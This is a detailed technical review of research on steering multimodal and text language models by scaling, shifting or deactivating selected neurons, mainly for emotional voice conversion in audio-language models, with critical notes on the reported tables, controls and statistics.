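Wang and colleagues learned separate multipliers for each task and didn't report how the multipliers for one task affect the other three. They measured effects across tasks only by deactivating neurons, which they had grouped by the tasks for which each neuron ranked in the top 1%.

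Neurons listed for only one task mostly affected that task. In Qwen2.5-VL, deactivating those listed only for question answering lowered the question-answering score by 14.8% of its original value and the other three scores by at most 2.1%. Deactivating those listed only for transcription lowered the transcription score by 9.2% and slightly improved the other three.

The shared neurons mattered more, though there were fewer of them. Deactivating the neurons shared by question answering and retrieval lowered the question-answering score by 26.0% and the retrieval score by 3.4%. Wang and colleagues scaled neurons from shared groups like this one, so multipliers tuned for question answering could well alter retrieval too.

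Which neurons matter also depends on the image. In Qwen2.5-VL, captioning performance fell most, by 16.1%, when Wang and colleagues deactivated the neurons that captioning shares with both question answering and transcription. Many of the images contained written words, so they covered the text and repeated the test. Deactivating the same group then reduced performance by 7.7%, while deactivating the neurons shared only with question answering reduced it by 13.3%, up from 6.1%. LLaVA showed the same reversal. Neurons chosen for captioning street signs and shop fronts may therefore be the wrong ones for captioning a landscape.

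## Emotional speech generation

Scaling neurons can do much more damage when a model speaks than when it takes a recognition test, because it has to get a whole sentence right instead of just naming an option. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues tested this in March 2026 on emotional voice conversion, using Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Kimi-Audio. In this task, the model hears a sentence in a neutral voice and has to repeat it in a happy, angry, sad or surprised voice without changing the words. Zhao and colleagues had already found emotion-sensitive neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio in their recognition study.

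The recordings come from the Emotional Speech Database, in which ten English speakers read the same 350 sentences. Zhao and colleagues divided the neutral recordings as follows:

| Use | Speakers | Sentences | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting neurons | 1–6 | 1–200 | 1,200 |
| Development | 1–6 | 201–250 | 300 |
| Development | 7–8 | 1–250 | 500 |
| Test, "seen" speakers | 1–8 | 251–350 | 800 |
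| Test, unseen speakers | 9–10 | 1–350 | 700 |

The reported number of development recordings is 1,100, but the listed speakers and sentences give 800. Each of the 1,500 test recordings is converted into four emotions, which gives 6,000 conversions per model and condition.

### What the models do without intervention

All three models were poor at the task. The table gives the percentage of clips that each automatic judge labelled with the requested emotion. The first number is from emotion2vec+large, which relies mainly on sound, and the second is from the audio-language model Qwen3-Omni-30B.

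| Requested emotion | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.13 / 10.93 | 10.60 / 16.00 | 3.73 / 12.93 |
| Happy | 45.40 / 10.13 | 39.60 / 7.87 | 2.13 / 5.33 |
| Sad | 52.20 / 21.60 | 42.89 / 31.93 | 2.33 / 9.80 |
| Surprised | 2.67 / 5.07 | 7.13 / 6.67 | 0.07 / 3.47 |
| Average | 25.10 / 11.93 | 25.06 / 15.62 | 2.07 / 7.88 |
| Word error rate | 19.00 | 2.82 | 2.95 |
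| UTMOS (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.18 | 4.26 |

Most failures were flat readings. In Qwen2.5-Omni, 57.2% of the outputs were labeled "neutral". The judges often disagreed, most of all about happiness. Emotion2vec+large labeled clips from Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio as happy more than four times as often as Qwen3-Omni did.

Kimi-Audio's averages in the table are the means of its four rows, whereas Zhao and colleagues print 15.62 and 7.13. The 15.62 appears to be the second average printed in the first position, and the 7.13 appears to be the surprise rate printed in the second. The mistake affects the ranking of the models, because Kimi-Audio is level with Qwen2.5-Omni under emotion2vec+large and leads under Qwen3-Omni.

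The misprinted averages don't seem to have affected the reported gains. Amplifying random neurons reportedly changed Kimi-Audio's rates by −0.76 and −0.12 points. If Zhao and colleagues had calculated those changes from the misprinted averages, the true drops would be about 10 and 9 points, which is implausible because amplifying random neurons hardly affected the other two models.

### Results of doubling the selected neurons

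In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues used up to 50 successful conversions per emotion to select 0.5% of the neurons in the language-model part of each model, then doubled those neurons' gate values. They amplified the neurons for either the requested emotion ("same emotion") or one of the other three ("other emotions"). The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Model | Selection rule | Same emotion | Other emotions | Word error rate |
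|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Margin | +4.27 / +3.60 | +0.34 / −0.05 | +10.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Deviation | +2.62 / +2.82 | +0.81 / +0.05 | +5.22 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Entropy | +1.82 / +1.07 | +2.21 / +1.83 | +15.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Firing probability | −2.15 / +0.04 | −1.89 / +0.07 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Random | +0.52 / +0.01 | n/a | +3.54 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Margin | −0.20 / +0.40 | −0.08 / +0.09 | 0.00 |
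| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Deviation | −0.22 / +0.33 | −0.17 / +0.16 | −0.11 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Entropy | −0.28 / +0.33 | −0.18 / +0.34 | −0.14 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Firing probability | −0.33 / −0.38 | −0.42 / −0.16 | +6.03 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Random | −0.05 / +0.14 | n/a | +0.19 |
| Kimi-Audio | Margin | +1.19 / +7.65 | −0.19 / +0.96 | +1.92 |
| Kimi-Audio | Deviation | −0.90 / +1.17 | −0.02 / +1.15 | +1.87 |
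| Kimi-Audio | Entropy | −0.72 / −0.48 | −0.89 / +0.46 | +0.08 |
| Kimi-Audio | Firing probability | +1.52 / +2.71 | +0.35 / +1.49 | +1.31 |
| Kimi-Audio | Random | −0.76 / −0.12 | n/a | +0.90 |

The margin rule gave Qwen2.5-Omni its largest gains under both judges. A gain of 4.27 points means about 256 more matching clips out of 6,000, compared with 31 more for random neurons. If the two conditions were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. It is still small in practical terms, and on average about 71% of clips failed to match the requested emotion under emotion2vec+large even after the intervention.

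The near-zero cross-effects rule out the explanation that amplification makes speech more expressive in general. If it did, amplifying happiness neurons would also help the model sound sad when asked. The sets chosen by entropy did behave that way in Qwen2.5-Omni, where amplifying the wrong emotion's neurons helped slightly more than amplifying the target emotion's. These sets also did the most damage to the words.

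Firing probability again failed to separate the emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, where the matching set and the other sets lowered the emotion2vec+large score by almost the same amount. This would be expected if the sets shared most of their neurons. But in Kimi-Audio, firing probability did better than the deviation rule, which was no more specific than chance. Only the margin rule produced clear gaps in two models, so a rule that works in one audio-language model may not work in another.

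Two of the printed self-cross gaps for the deviation rule under Qwen3-Omni are slightly wrong. The gap should be 2.77 instead of 2.30 for Qwen2.5-Omni and +0.17 instead of −0.18 for MiniCPM-o. The ranking in Qwen2.5-Omni doesn't change, because the margin rule's gap is larger, at 3.65.

### The cost in wrong words

Qwen2.5-Omni's speech became more emotional, but its word error rate rose from 19.00% to 29.65%. Changing random neurons raised it to 22.54%, so about a third of the rise could come from disturbing any 0.5% of the network. The share may be larger, because Zhao and colleagues didn't match the random neurons to the selected ones for activity or layer.

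The predicted naturalness score, UTMOS, fell only from 4.00 to 3.99. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the speech stays fluent while its meaning drifts from the original sentence. The errors are in the model's written text, which fits that conclusion, but an average can't show whether many sentences drifted or a few outputs ran too long.

Cross-effects can be low even when the model changes the content. If amplifying sadness neurons makes the model add "I'm so sorry" to a sentence, and amplifying happiness neurons makes it add "how wonderful", each effect is specific to its emotion, so the table looks the same as if only the voice had changed. The gain under emotion2vec+large is evidence that the sound of Qwen2.5-Omni's speech changed too, because that judge depends less on the words.

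The evidence for a change in the voice is much weaker in Kimi-Audio. The gain was 7.65 points, or 459 clips, when Qwen3-Omni labelled the emotions, but only 1.19 points, which could be chance, when emotion2vec+large did. Ge and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni seems to identify emotion more from words than from the voice. Changes in wording could account for the whole gain, even though Kimi-Audio's word error rate rose by only 1.92 points. If the sentences average eight words, two changed words in each of those 459 clips would raise the rate by 1.91 points. Alternatively, emotion2vec+large may miss real changes in Kimi-Audio's voice, which has the lowest predicted naturalness of the three. Running Qwen3-Omni again on only the clips with unchanged words would help to decide between these explanations.

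### How many successes each neuron set rests on

Zhao and colleagues required successful conversions to pass a speech emotion recognition (SER) filter. They probably used emotion2vec+large for this, since they introduce it as their SER judge and Qwen3-Omni as a supplementary one, but they also call both models SER judges.

If it did, the anger set for Qwen2.5-Omni would be built from one or two clips at the test rate of 0.13%, and the check on words might remove those. Even sets built from up to ten successes had weak and inconsistent effects.

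The results for anger seem too strong for a set of neurons selected from only two clips. Amplifying the anger neurons gave strong gains, including for new speakers, and the anger set agreed best with a set selected from human-approved clips. There are several possible explanations. Qwen3-Omni may have done the filtering, in which case about 130 angry conversions would have passed the emotion check. The selection recordings may have been easier than the test recordings, although six of the ten speakers appear in both. Or human listeners may also have approved few angry clips, including the same ones, in which case the two sets would agree because they were selected from shared clips. A count of the successful conversions used to select each set would settle the question.

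*Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, a later paper from the same group, shows how such shortages can arise. The target was again 50 correct examples per emotion, and when a model fell short, the study used whatever was available. MiniCPM-o 4.5 had a total of 36 fear examples across eight languages, with none in Arabic or Polish.

Under the margin rule, a shortage of clips for one emotion also affects the others. If anger had only two clips, its average would be very noisy, and anger would rank first or second for many neurons by chance. This would either remove those neurons from the sets where they belong or shrink their margins there.

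### Why MiniCPM-o barely responded

In MiniCPM-o 4.5, no selection rule changed the match rate for the requested emotion by more than 0.40 points, or 24 clips. This could be partly because too few conversions succeeded. If emotion2vec+large accepted conversions at the same rates as in the test, it would accept about 45 angry, 28 sad, 26 happy and one surprised from the selection recordings. But Qwen2.5-Omni would have had a similar shortage for anger and still responded.

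Scaling the model's neurons does affect its accuracy in recognition tests. In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) scaled the selected gate values by 1.5, half the increase used in the speech study. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, this raised accuracy on the matching emotion by 3.86 points for voices and 4.07 for faces, and lowered it on other emotions by less than one point. Scaling random sets of neurons, averaged over five draws, changed accuracy by at most 0.14 points.

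Scaling therefore works in this model when the output is a single letter, but not when it is emotional speech. This may be because doubling can only strengthen existing activity, and MiniCPM-o rarely sounded emotional to begin with. When it reads a sentence neutrally, the sadness neurons may be almost inactive throughout. In a recognition test, by contrast, an emotional recording can activate them even when the model answers "neutral". Measuring the selected neurons' average gate values in failed conversions would test this explanation.

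A different explanation is that the speech does change, but too little to be given a different label. Listeners comparing pairs of clips might notice a small change, but Zhao and colleagues ran their listening test only on Qwen2.5-Omni.

### Neurons selected from clips that people accepted

Zhao and colleagues repeated the selection for Qwen2.5-Omni using conversions that people had judged successful, instead of those a classifier had. Most of the neurons in the resulting sets differed from those in the original sets. Doubling their activations raised the match rate by 3.15 points when measured with emotion2vec+large and 2.92 with Qwen3-Omni, with cross-effects of +0.62 and +0.11. The word error rate rose by 5.56 points, about half as much as with the original sets.

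Human filtering kept 74% of the gain under emotion2vec+large and 81% under Qwen3-Omni, with about half the damage. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people tended to accept clips that were faithful to the original sentence, so the selector found fewer neurons linked to changed words. This is plausible, but the new sets may simply be weaker. Scaling the original sets by less than two also lowers both the gain and the damage, so a fair comparison would adjust the strengths until the gains are equal and then compare word error rates.

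Selecting 0.1% of the neurons had a weak effect, which grew stronger at 0.3% and 0.5%. At 1%, side effects became more visible. For instance, amplifying happiness neurons while asking for sad speech raised the share of clips labelled sad by 4.4 points, even though making speech happier should not do that. The larger set may include neurons for emotional speech of any kind, or for following the instruction to sound emotional.

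Using up to 100 successes per emotion instead of 50 didn't strengthen the intended effect in proportion, but it reduced the changes in other emotions. More examples seem to help mainly by removing neurons that don't belong in the set.

### The listening test

Twenty people aged 21 to 32, all proficient in English, each compared the same 100 pairs of clips from Qwen2.5-Omni, 25 for each emotion. One clip in each pair came from the unmodified model and the other from the model with doubled gate values in the margin-selected neurons. Both clips in a pair used the same source recording and instruction, and Zhao and colleagues equalised their volume. The listeners chose the clip that better matched a named emotion, or said that they couldn't decide.

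Listeners chose the modified clip in 62% of comparisons and the unmodified one in 27%, and were undecided in 11%. They chose the modified clip most often for happy speech (69%) and least often for angry speech (54%).

This effect is larger than the automatic judges' labels suggest, but both results can be right, because a listener can prefer a clip that is only slightly sadder, even if a judge would give both clips the same label. The 35-point lead therefore means that people could usually hear some difference in the intended direction, not that the intervention made a third of the clips sound sad, happy, angry or surprised when they hadn't before.

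The 2,000 answers are also weaker evidence than 2,000 answers about different pairs would be, because they cover only 100 pairs. When twenty people agree about one striking clip, their answers add little to what five people's would have shown. A handful of pairs is unlikely to account for a lead this large, but the results for single emotions depend on only 25 pairs each.

The listening test confirms that people perceive more of the requested emotion, but it can't show whether they perceive it in the voice or in the words. Listeners were not asked whether the words were right, and at this setting the model's written text has a word error rate of almost 30%. A listener who heard "I can't believe it!" added to a neutral sentence could reasonably choose that clip as the more surprised one.

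### New speakers and familiar sentences

The effect on speakers whose recordings played no part in selecting the neurons depended on the emotion:

- Angry speech gained strongly for both seen and unseen speakers.
- Surprised speech still gained for unseen speakers, but less.
- Sad speech gained noticeably less for unseen speakers than for seen ones.
- Happy speech gained a little for seen speakers and nothing, or slightly less than nothing, for unseen ones.

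The unseen group has only two speakers. Each contributed 350 recordings, so the confidence intervals are fairly narrow, but they don't measure how much the effect would vary between new speakers. A quarter of the recordings in the "seen" group come from speakers 7 and 8, whose voices Zhao and colleagues used for development but not for selecting neurons. If the effect depends on familiar voices, including these two speakers makes the measured difference between the groups too small.

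Zhao and colleagues state that the test data share neither speakers nor sentences with the selection and development data, but this can only be true of speaker-sentence combinations. The seen-speaker test reuses speakers with new sentences. The unseen-speaker test has new speakers, but 57% of its recordings use sentences 1 to 200, which were also used to select neurons. If some of the selected neurons respond to particular words, the results for new speakers are too favourable. Separate results for the 200 recordings of sentences 251 to 350 by speakers 9 and 10 would be a cleaner test, because both the speakers and the sentences are new.

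The results for happy speech are odd given that happy clips did best in the listening test. Emotion2vec+large already classified 45.40% of Qwen2.5-Omni's clips as happy, and making those clips happier would please listeners without adding any matches. The listeners may also have heard mostly seen speakers, or reacted to cheerful words.

Zhao and colleagues expect that selecting neurons from more varied recordings would make the control work for more speakers. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, their study of emotion recognition in 12 languages, offers some support. It compares neurons selected from English alone with neurons selected by averaging scores over eight languages, with a small penalty for neurons whose scores vary. On four languages not used for selection, scaling the eight-language neurons gave a larger self-cross gap than scaling the English ones in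 Kimi-Audio (6.34 points against 4.70) and MiniCPM-o 4.5 (6.48 against 4.70). In Qwen2.5-Omni the gain was small (3.64 against 3.14), and neurons selected from Mandarin alone did slightly better, at 3.97. Each language came from a different collection of recordings, so the benefit may come as much from more speakers and recording conditions as from more languages.

### The language model and the speech synthesis module

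The selected neurons lie mostly in the middle and later layers of each model's language-model part. In Qwen2.5-Omni they are concentrated in layers 11 to 15, with peaks for happiness and surprise. In Kimi-Audio they are concentrated mainly in layers 19 to 22, with additional peaks for happiness and anger in layer 26. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, which has 36 layers rather than the other models' 28, they are more spread out but still more common in the second half. Because these are only counts of selected neurons, researchers would have to amplify the neurons in one group of layers at a time to learn which layers matter for control.

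Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole procedure in Qwen2.5-Omni's speech synthesis module, which turns the language model's output into sound and so seems a natural place to change the tone of voice without changing the words. They selected 0.5% of the module's neurons and doubled their gate values. The margin-selected sets changed the match rate by +0.12 points under emotion2vec+large and −0.42 under Qwen3-Omni, and no selection rule produced a self-cross gap above 0.20.

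They also cite the almost unchanged word error rate as a sign that the intervention had little effect. The rate can't show this, because it covers only the language model's written text. UTMOS is a better indicator here, and it changed by at most 0.04.

The random-neuron results need checking because they are nearly identical for two unrelated sets in different parts of the model. Modifying random neurons in the synthesis module changed the match rates by +0.52 and +0.02 points, and modifying random neurons in the language model changed them by +0.52 and +0.01. The similarity could be a coincidence or a copying error.

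The null result may mean that Qwen2.5-Omni's language model determines the emotion and the synthesis module only renders it. If so, the lack of a cleaner way to change only the voice is a limitation, because the neurons that do affect emotion are in the part of the model that also generates the words.

Some speech synthesis networks can be controlled by changing their internal activations. *Steering Speech-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers controlled the emotion of synthesized speech by adding the average difference between emotional and neutral activations. A dense change of that kind might also work in Qwen2.5-Omni's speech synthesis module, where Zhao and colleagues tried only scaling.

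### Replications and later work

No other group appears to have repeated the voice-conversion experiment as of October 2026. Little related work exists for comparison, and *Steering Speech-Language Models* notes that few researchers have tried to steer speech models with directions in their activations. The original group's two August papers test only recognition, so they can't confirm that the neurons change how a model speaks.

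A finding from the later work may help explain the wrong words. In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao and colleagues selected neurons from voice recordings, then scaled them while the model looked at photographs of faces. Accuracy on the matching emotion rose by 6.93 points in Gemma-4-12B-it, a Google model that takes in both images and sound, by 3.20 in Qwen2.5-Omni and by 1.80 in MiniCPM-o 4.5. Neurons selected from faces also helped with voices. At least some of these neurons therefore respond to an emotion in general rather than to how it sounds. If the same is true of the neurons selected for voice conversion, amplifying them would push the model to express sadness in any way it can, including through its choice of words. This is a conjecture, because the neurons selected for recognition and for generation are largely different.

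The closest independent evidence comes from text-to-speech models built on language models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports that emotional variation is spread over several sparse autoencoder features, and that changing a small subset of them is enough to add or suppress an emotion. The study's 20 human raters scored speech made with the selected features higher for both emotion and naturalness than speech made with random features. The voice-conversion listening test had no such control. The study supports the broader idea that a few components inside the language model can control emotion, but it doesn't replicate the result for neurons, because each feature can change the whole hidden state.

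## Scaling, shifting and clamping compared at different strengths

The main speech results all come from doubling gate values. Zhao and colleagues also tried an additive shift, a floor and deactivation on the same sets of neurons, but only in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

### Four operations on the same neurons

Zhao and colleagues report that scaling gave the most consistent gains when the amplified neurons matched the requested emotion. The additive shift and the floor both noticeably affected sad speech, but neither produced gains across all four emotions. Deactivating an emotion's neurons lowered the match rate for that emotion.

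This ranking is tentative because Zhao and colleagues matched the strengths only roughly and don't describe how. They then varied only the strength of scaling, so a shift or a floor might do better at a value they didn't try. They also discuss only how the shift and the floor affect emotion, so it is unclear whether either one does less damage to the words.

Deactivation has the opposite effect to doubling, as the linear approximation predicts. However, the test has little power for some emotions. Emotion2vec+large labelled only two of the unmodified model's 1,500 angry conversions as angry, so deactivation had almost no angry speech to remove.

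Deactivating the neurons for other emotions also often failed to produce the requested one. This makes sense because the model's usual failure is a flat reading, which contains little happiness or anger to suppress.

### Why shifts and floors may work less well

Scaling may work better because it leaves inactive neurons unchanged, while shifts and floors raise their gate values above zero. Suppose a selected neuron has a gate value of 1 at four tokens and 0 at six others. At the four active tokens, each unit of gate value adds 0.5 to the score for the emotion. At the six inactive tokens, the second-branch value has the opposite sign, so each unit would subtract 0.2. The table compares three operations that each add four units of gate value in total.

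| Operation | Active tokens | Silent tokens | Total change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | +2.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Additive shift of 0.4 | +0.8 | −0.48 | +0.32 |
| Floor at 0.67 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Doubling the same neuron's activation makes the emotion much stronger, shifting it makes the emotion slightly stronger, and setting a floor makes the emotion weaker. If each unit instead added 0.2 at the silent tokens, the shift would raise the score by 1.28 and the floor would raise it by 0.8. The sadness neurons may be closer to this second case.

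This is one of several hypotheses. Sadness was the emotion that Qwen2.5-Omni converted most successfully before any intervention, so it probably supplied more examples for selecting neurons and more clips whose label a small intervention could change. Adding the same constant to every neuron may also be too much for neurons with small gate values and too little for the rest. Applying the shift only at tokens where the gate is already open would help to separate these explanations, because the restricted shift should work almost as well as scaling if silent tokens are the problem.

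Both operations were also designed for a different kind of target. Zhao and colleagues cite work on dense steering directions as the model for their shift, and work on sparse autoencoder features as the model for their floor. In both lines of work, researchers raise a number that multiplies a fixed direction. But a gate value multiplies v times the neuron's column, and that direction reverses when v changes sign, which can happen from one token to the next.

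### Stronger scaling in speech

Zhao and colleagues scaled the margin-selected neurons at four strengths. The two weakest appear to be α = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the range they recommend for keeping the words nearly intact. The table lists changes in the match rate in percentage points, with emotion2vec+large first and Qwen3-Omni second.

| α | Multiplier | Same emotion | Other emotions | Self-cross gap | Word error rate | UTMOS |
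|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | +0.78 / +0.37 | +0.48 / −0.09 | +0.30 / +0.45 | 19.33% | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | +2.00 / +1.13 | −0.11 / −0.22 | +2.11 / +1.36 | 20.67% | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2 | +4.27 / +3.60 | +0.34 / −0.05 | +3.93 / +3.65 | 29.65% | 3.99 |
| 2 | 3 | +8.89 / +20.67 | −0.14 / +0.02 | +9.02 / +20.64 | 203.65% | 3.91 |

As the strength increases, each point gained on emotion comes with a larger rise in word error rate. Under emotion2vec+large, the word error rate rises by 0.4 points per point gained at the weakest setting, 0.8 at the next, 2.5 at α = 1 and 21 at α = 2. Even at α = 2, only about a third of the clips match the requested emotion under either judge.

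The two judges also diverge at the highest strength. Raising α from 1 to 2 roughly doubles the gain under emotion2vec+large but increases it almost sixfold under Qwen3-Omni, which seems to rely more on words. Much of the 20.67-point gain under Qwen3-Omni may therefore come from emotional words the steered model added. The 8.89-point gain under emotion2vec+large, the acoustic judge, is probably the better measure of how much the voice changed.

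A word error rate of 203.65% means the model added more words than the original sentences contained. Zhao and colleagues attribute the errors to drifting meaning, but word error rate doesn't measure meaning. A model that says the right sentence three times has a rate of 200% even though the meaning hasn't changed.

A few runaway outputs could also account for much of the average. The average would be this high if about 9% of outputs had an error rate of 2,000% and the rest stayed at the original 19%. A length limit would prevent most of those errors, but it wouldn't help if every sentence had gained a few extra phrases.

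Naturalness barely changes, with UTMOS falling by only 0.09. The self-cross gap is at its widest, but it is based only on emotion labels, so it can be wide even when the content is ruined.

A near-zero average cross-effect is also weaker evidence than it seems. As measured with emotion2vec+large, the unmodified model almost never produces angry or surprised speech, so amplifying the wrong neurons can hardly lower the match rates for those emotions. Six of the twelve cross-effects concern these two emotions, and they pull the average towards zero unless amplification raises the match rates.

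The weaker settings preserve the words but have little detectable effect. Under emotion2vec+large, the gain at α = 0.3 is no larger than the standard error of about 0.8 points, while the gain at α = 0.5 is about 2.5 times as large. Zhao and colleagues ran their listening test only at α = 1, so no listeners have judged whether α = 0.5 is a better compromise. The strength comparison also lacks a control with random neurons, so it is unclear how much of the damage at α = 2 would come from tripling the activations of any 0.5% of the network's neurons.

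### More neurons or more strength

Adding neurons involves a similar trade-off. The intended effect grew as the set increased from 0.1% to 0.5% of the neurons, but side effects became easier to see at 1%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the emotion signal is spread across many neurons, so a very small set misses part of it.

In theory, a larger set with weaker scaling could be more precise. If the unrelated effects of different neurons are independent, doubling the number of neurons and halving α leaves the intended push unchanged and reduces the unrelated push by 29%. This assumes that the added neurons are as useful as the original ones, which is unlikely because under the margin rule, neurons are added in decreasing order of margin.

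The speech experiments can't show whether the size of the set or the strength has the larger effect, because Zhao and colleagues varied the size only at α = 1 and the strength only at 0.5% of the neurons. Comparing 1% of the neurons at α = 0.5 with 0.5% at α = 1 would test this directly.

### A separate multiplier for each neuron

Further evidence on these operations comes from text models, or from models tested only on text. It can show how scaling and shifting behave in similar networks, but not whether they preserve a spoken sentence.

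Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, replaced the uniform factor with a multiplier for each neuron, and applied it to all the MLP neurons instead of a small set. For neuron n, the multiplier is

1 + κB_n / (C_n + λ).

B_n measures how much a small increase in the neuron's multiplier raises the probability of wanted words, such as a refusal after a harmful request, or lowers that of unwanted ones. C_n measures how strongly the same increase disturbs the model's predictions on general text. The constant λ prevents very small values of C_n from producing huge multipliers, and κ sets the overall strength.

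With κ = 0.5 and λ = 1, a neuron with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1 gets a multiplier of 1.5. If its cost is 9, the multiplier is 1.1. A neuron with a benefit of −2 and a cost of 1 gets 0.5, so the method weakens it, whereas selection by firing rate can't distinguish neurons to strengthen from neurons to weaken.

Wu and colleagues limited the multipliers for safety and toxicity to between 0.25 and 1.75 to avoid extreme changes, but set no limit for hallucination (false answers). General capability in the table is an average over tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

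| Model and behaviour | Rate before | Rate after | Change in general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, complying with harmful requests | 15.50% | 1.75% | −1.11 points |
| Qwen3-4B, toxic text | 19.17% | 1.00% | no loss |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, hallucination | 17.75% | 0.75% | −0.06 points |

The most direct evidence on uniform scaling comes from a comparison on Llama-3. When Wu and colleagues scaled all the selected neurons by the same factor, they reduced harmful answers about as much as with separate multipliers, but the model lost 8.56 points of capability instead of 3.56. The uniform version also selected neurons by benefit alone and used only a subset of them, so the difference isn't due to the uniform factor alone.

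The method reduced hallucination in Qwen3-4B only modestly, as did the comparison methods, and increasing the strength didn't always help.

Wu and colleagues' limit of 1.75 fits the speech results, in which multipliers of 1.3 and 1.5 kept the words nearly intact and multipliers of 2 and 3 damaged them. This may be a coincidence, because they chose the limit for other models and behaviours, and their hallucination result shows that a model can keep its general capability without a limit. Their capability tests also wouldn't reveal whether a model can still repeat a sentence word for word.

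Another of their experiments shows that the damage depends on which neurons are scaled, even when the scaling strength and the number of neurons stay the same. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they doubled the values of 8,000 neurons at a time, choosing each group from a different part of a ranking by how much the neurons disturb the model's predictions. Capability fell more for groups that disturbed the predictions more. A random control set in the speech study could therefore do more or less damage than the emotion neurons simply because its neurons disturb predictions by a different amount.

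Wu and colleagues also checked how well local approximations predict an intervention's effects. When they halved the values of 8,000 neurons, almost all the predictions were within 20% of the measured change. This supports the linear reasoning about moderate scaling, but the result may not extend to tripling gate values, which changes them four times as much as halving does.

### Shifting one neuron after the multiplication

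Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *Your AI, On a Dial* that an additive shift can work well with a single neuron. They used this method to control how readily five language models recommend buying a stock. They gave each model equal amounts of positive and negative evidence about 427 stocks and made it choose between buying and selling. Their score is the number of "buy" answers minus the number of "sell" answers, divided by the total, so it runs from −1 to +1.

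They first used gradients to find neurons that affect the choice. For each candidate, they used half of the stocks to estimate the shift that would produce a given score, then checked the prediction on the other half. They kept the neuron with the smallest error.

Increasing the shift moved the score steadily in one direction in all five models. In Qwen3-8B, a shift of −11.44 lowered the score from +0.575 to −0.010 and changed 29.6% of the decisions. Shifting could move the score across nearly the whole range from −1 to +1 in four models, but the range was narrower in DeepSeek-R1-14B.

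In two of the models, a positive shift made selling more likely instead of buying. This happens because the sign of a neuron's column is arbitrary and Park and colleagues shift the product gv, not the gate. Calibrating each neuron separately corrects for the sign.

The calibration may also explain why a shift worked here but not for most emotions in speech. Park and colleagues chose their neuron for its effect on the output and tuned the strength for that neuron alone. Zhao and colleagues chose thousands of neurons by firing rate, shifted their gates by the same amount and needed the model to produce a whole sentence correctly. The speech result is therefore evidence against only one simple form of additive shift. Shifting the product, with a separate sign and strength for each neuron, might work better.

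Changing the neuron shifted the models' bias but had little effect on how they responded to evidence. Park and colleagues varied the mix of positive and negative evidence and fitted a curve to the answers. In Qwen3-8B, the balance of evidence at which the model was equally likely to buy or sell moved from −0.346 to +0.019, while the slope changed only from 1.81 to 1.98. In signal detection theory, this resembles a change in criterion with little change in discrimination.

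Side effects on seven other benchmarks were small. The largest fall was 1.60 points, and no fall remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But some effects grew with the strength of the shift, so the neuron that controls investment decisions evidently influences other answers too. As Park and colleagues moved Qwen3-8B's score to +0.3, 0 and −0.3, its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by 1.59, 2.57 and 4.04 points. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.50, 1.10 and 1.40 points.

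The right strength also depends on the task. When Qwen3-8B had to search company earnings calls for its own evidence, Park and colleagues needed a shift of −34.42 to make it neutral, three times the original value. A strength calibrated on short recognition tests could also be wrong for generating speech.

### Scaling neurons and amplifying a shared pattern

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang and colleagues compared scaling with subspace steering. They applied both to repetition, a text model's tendency to get stuck in a loop, in 23 models. For scaling, they selected 20 to 61 neurons per model and multiplied their values by −1, 0, 1, 2 or 3. Subspace steering finds a few directions along which the selected neurons vary together when the model repeats itself, and amplifies or reverses only that part of their activity.

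Suppose two neurons each have an average value of 5, and the pattern is that they rise together. At a token where both values are 6, doubling them gives 12, while subspace steering with the same factor doubles only their deviation from the average and gives 7. Subspace steering therefore leaves the neurons' steady activity unchanged, along with any changes that don't fit the pattern, such as one neuron rising while the other falls.

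Subspace steering and scaling both raised repetition in every model between the lowest and highest strengths, by an average of 11.9 and 2.9 percentage points respectively. Wang and colleagues caution that this isn't a fair ranking, because the two strengths have no common unit. They also based the scaling on the neurons' contributions to the MLP output and the subspace on their activations, so the difference could come from the choice of operation or the choice of neurons.

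With each method, the repetition rate never fell as strength increased in 15 of the 23 models. In the others, it generally rose around the unmodified setting, then levelled off or fell slightly at the highest strength. Some models already repeated themselves in about 90% of cases, which left little room for an increase.

Wang and colleagues argue that general damage doesn't explain these results, because perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a model, changed little. This is weak evidence when the text is repetitive, because repetition is easy to predict and perplexity can stay low while the text becomes useless. Similarly, UTMOS stayed high while Qwen2.5-Omni added words to its sentences.

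### Deactivation with unexpected results

Deactivating neurons doesn't always give as clear a result as it did for emotional speech. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, studied neurons for six emotions and four rhetorical devices in text models. They report that conventional masking, which removes or replaces neurons' values, has "counterintuitive" effects and isn't a reliable way to verify what the neurons do.

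Such effects could occur even if the neurons are involved in the emotion, for example if some neurons have the wrong sign or later layers compensate. Setting a value to zero can also be a drastic change for a neuron that is normally active.

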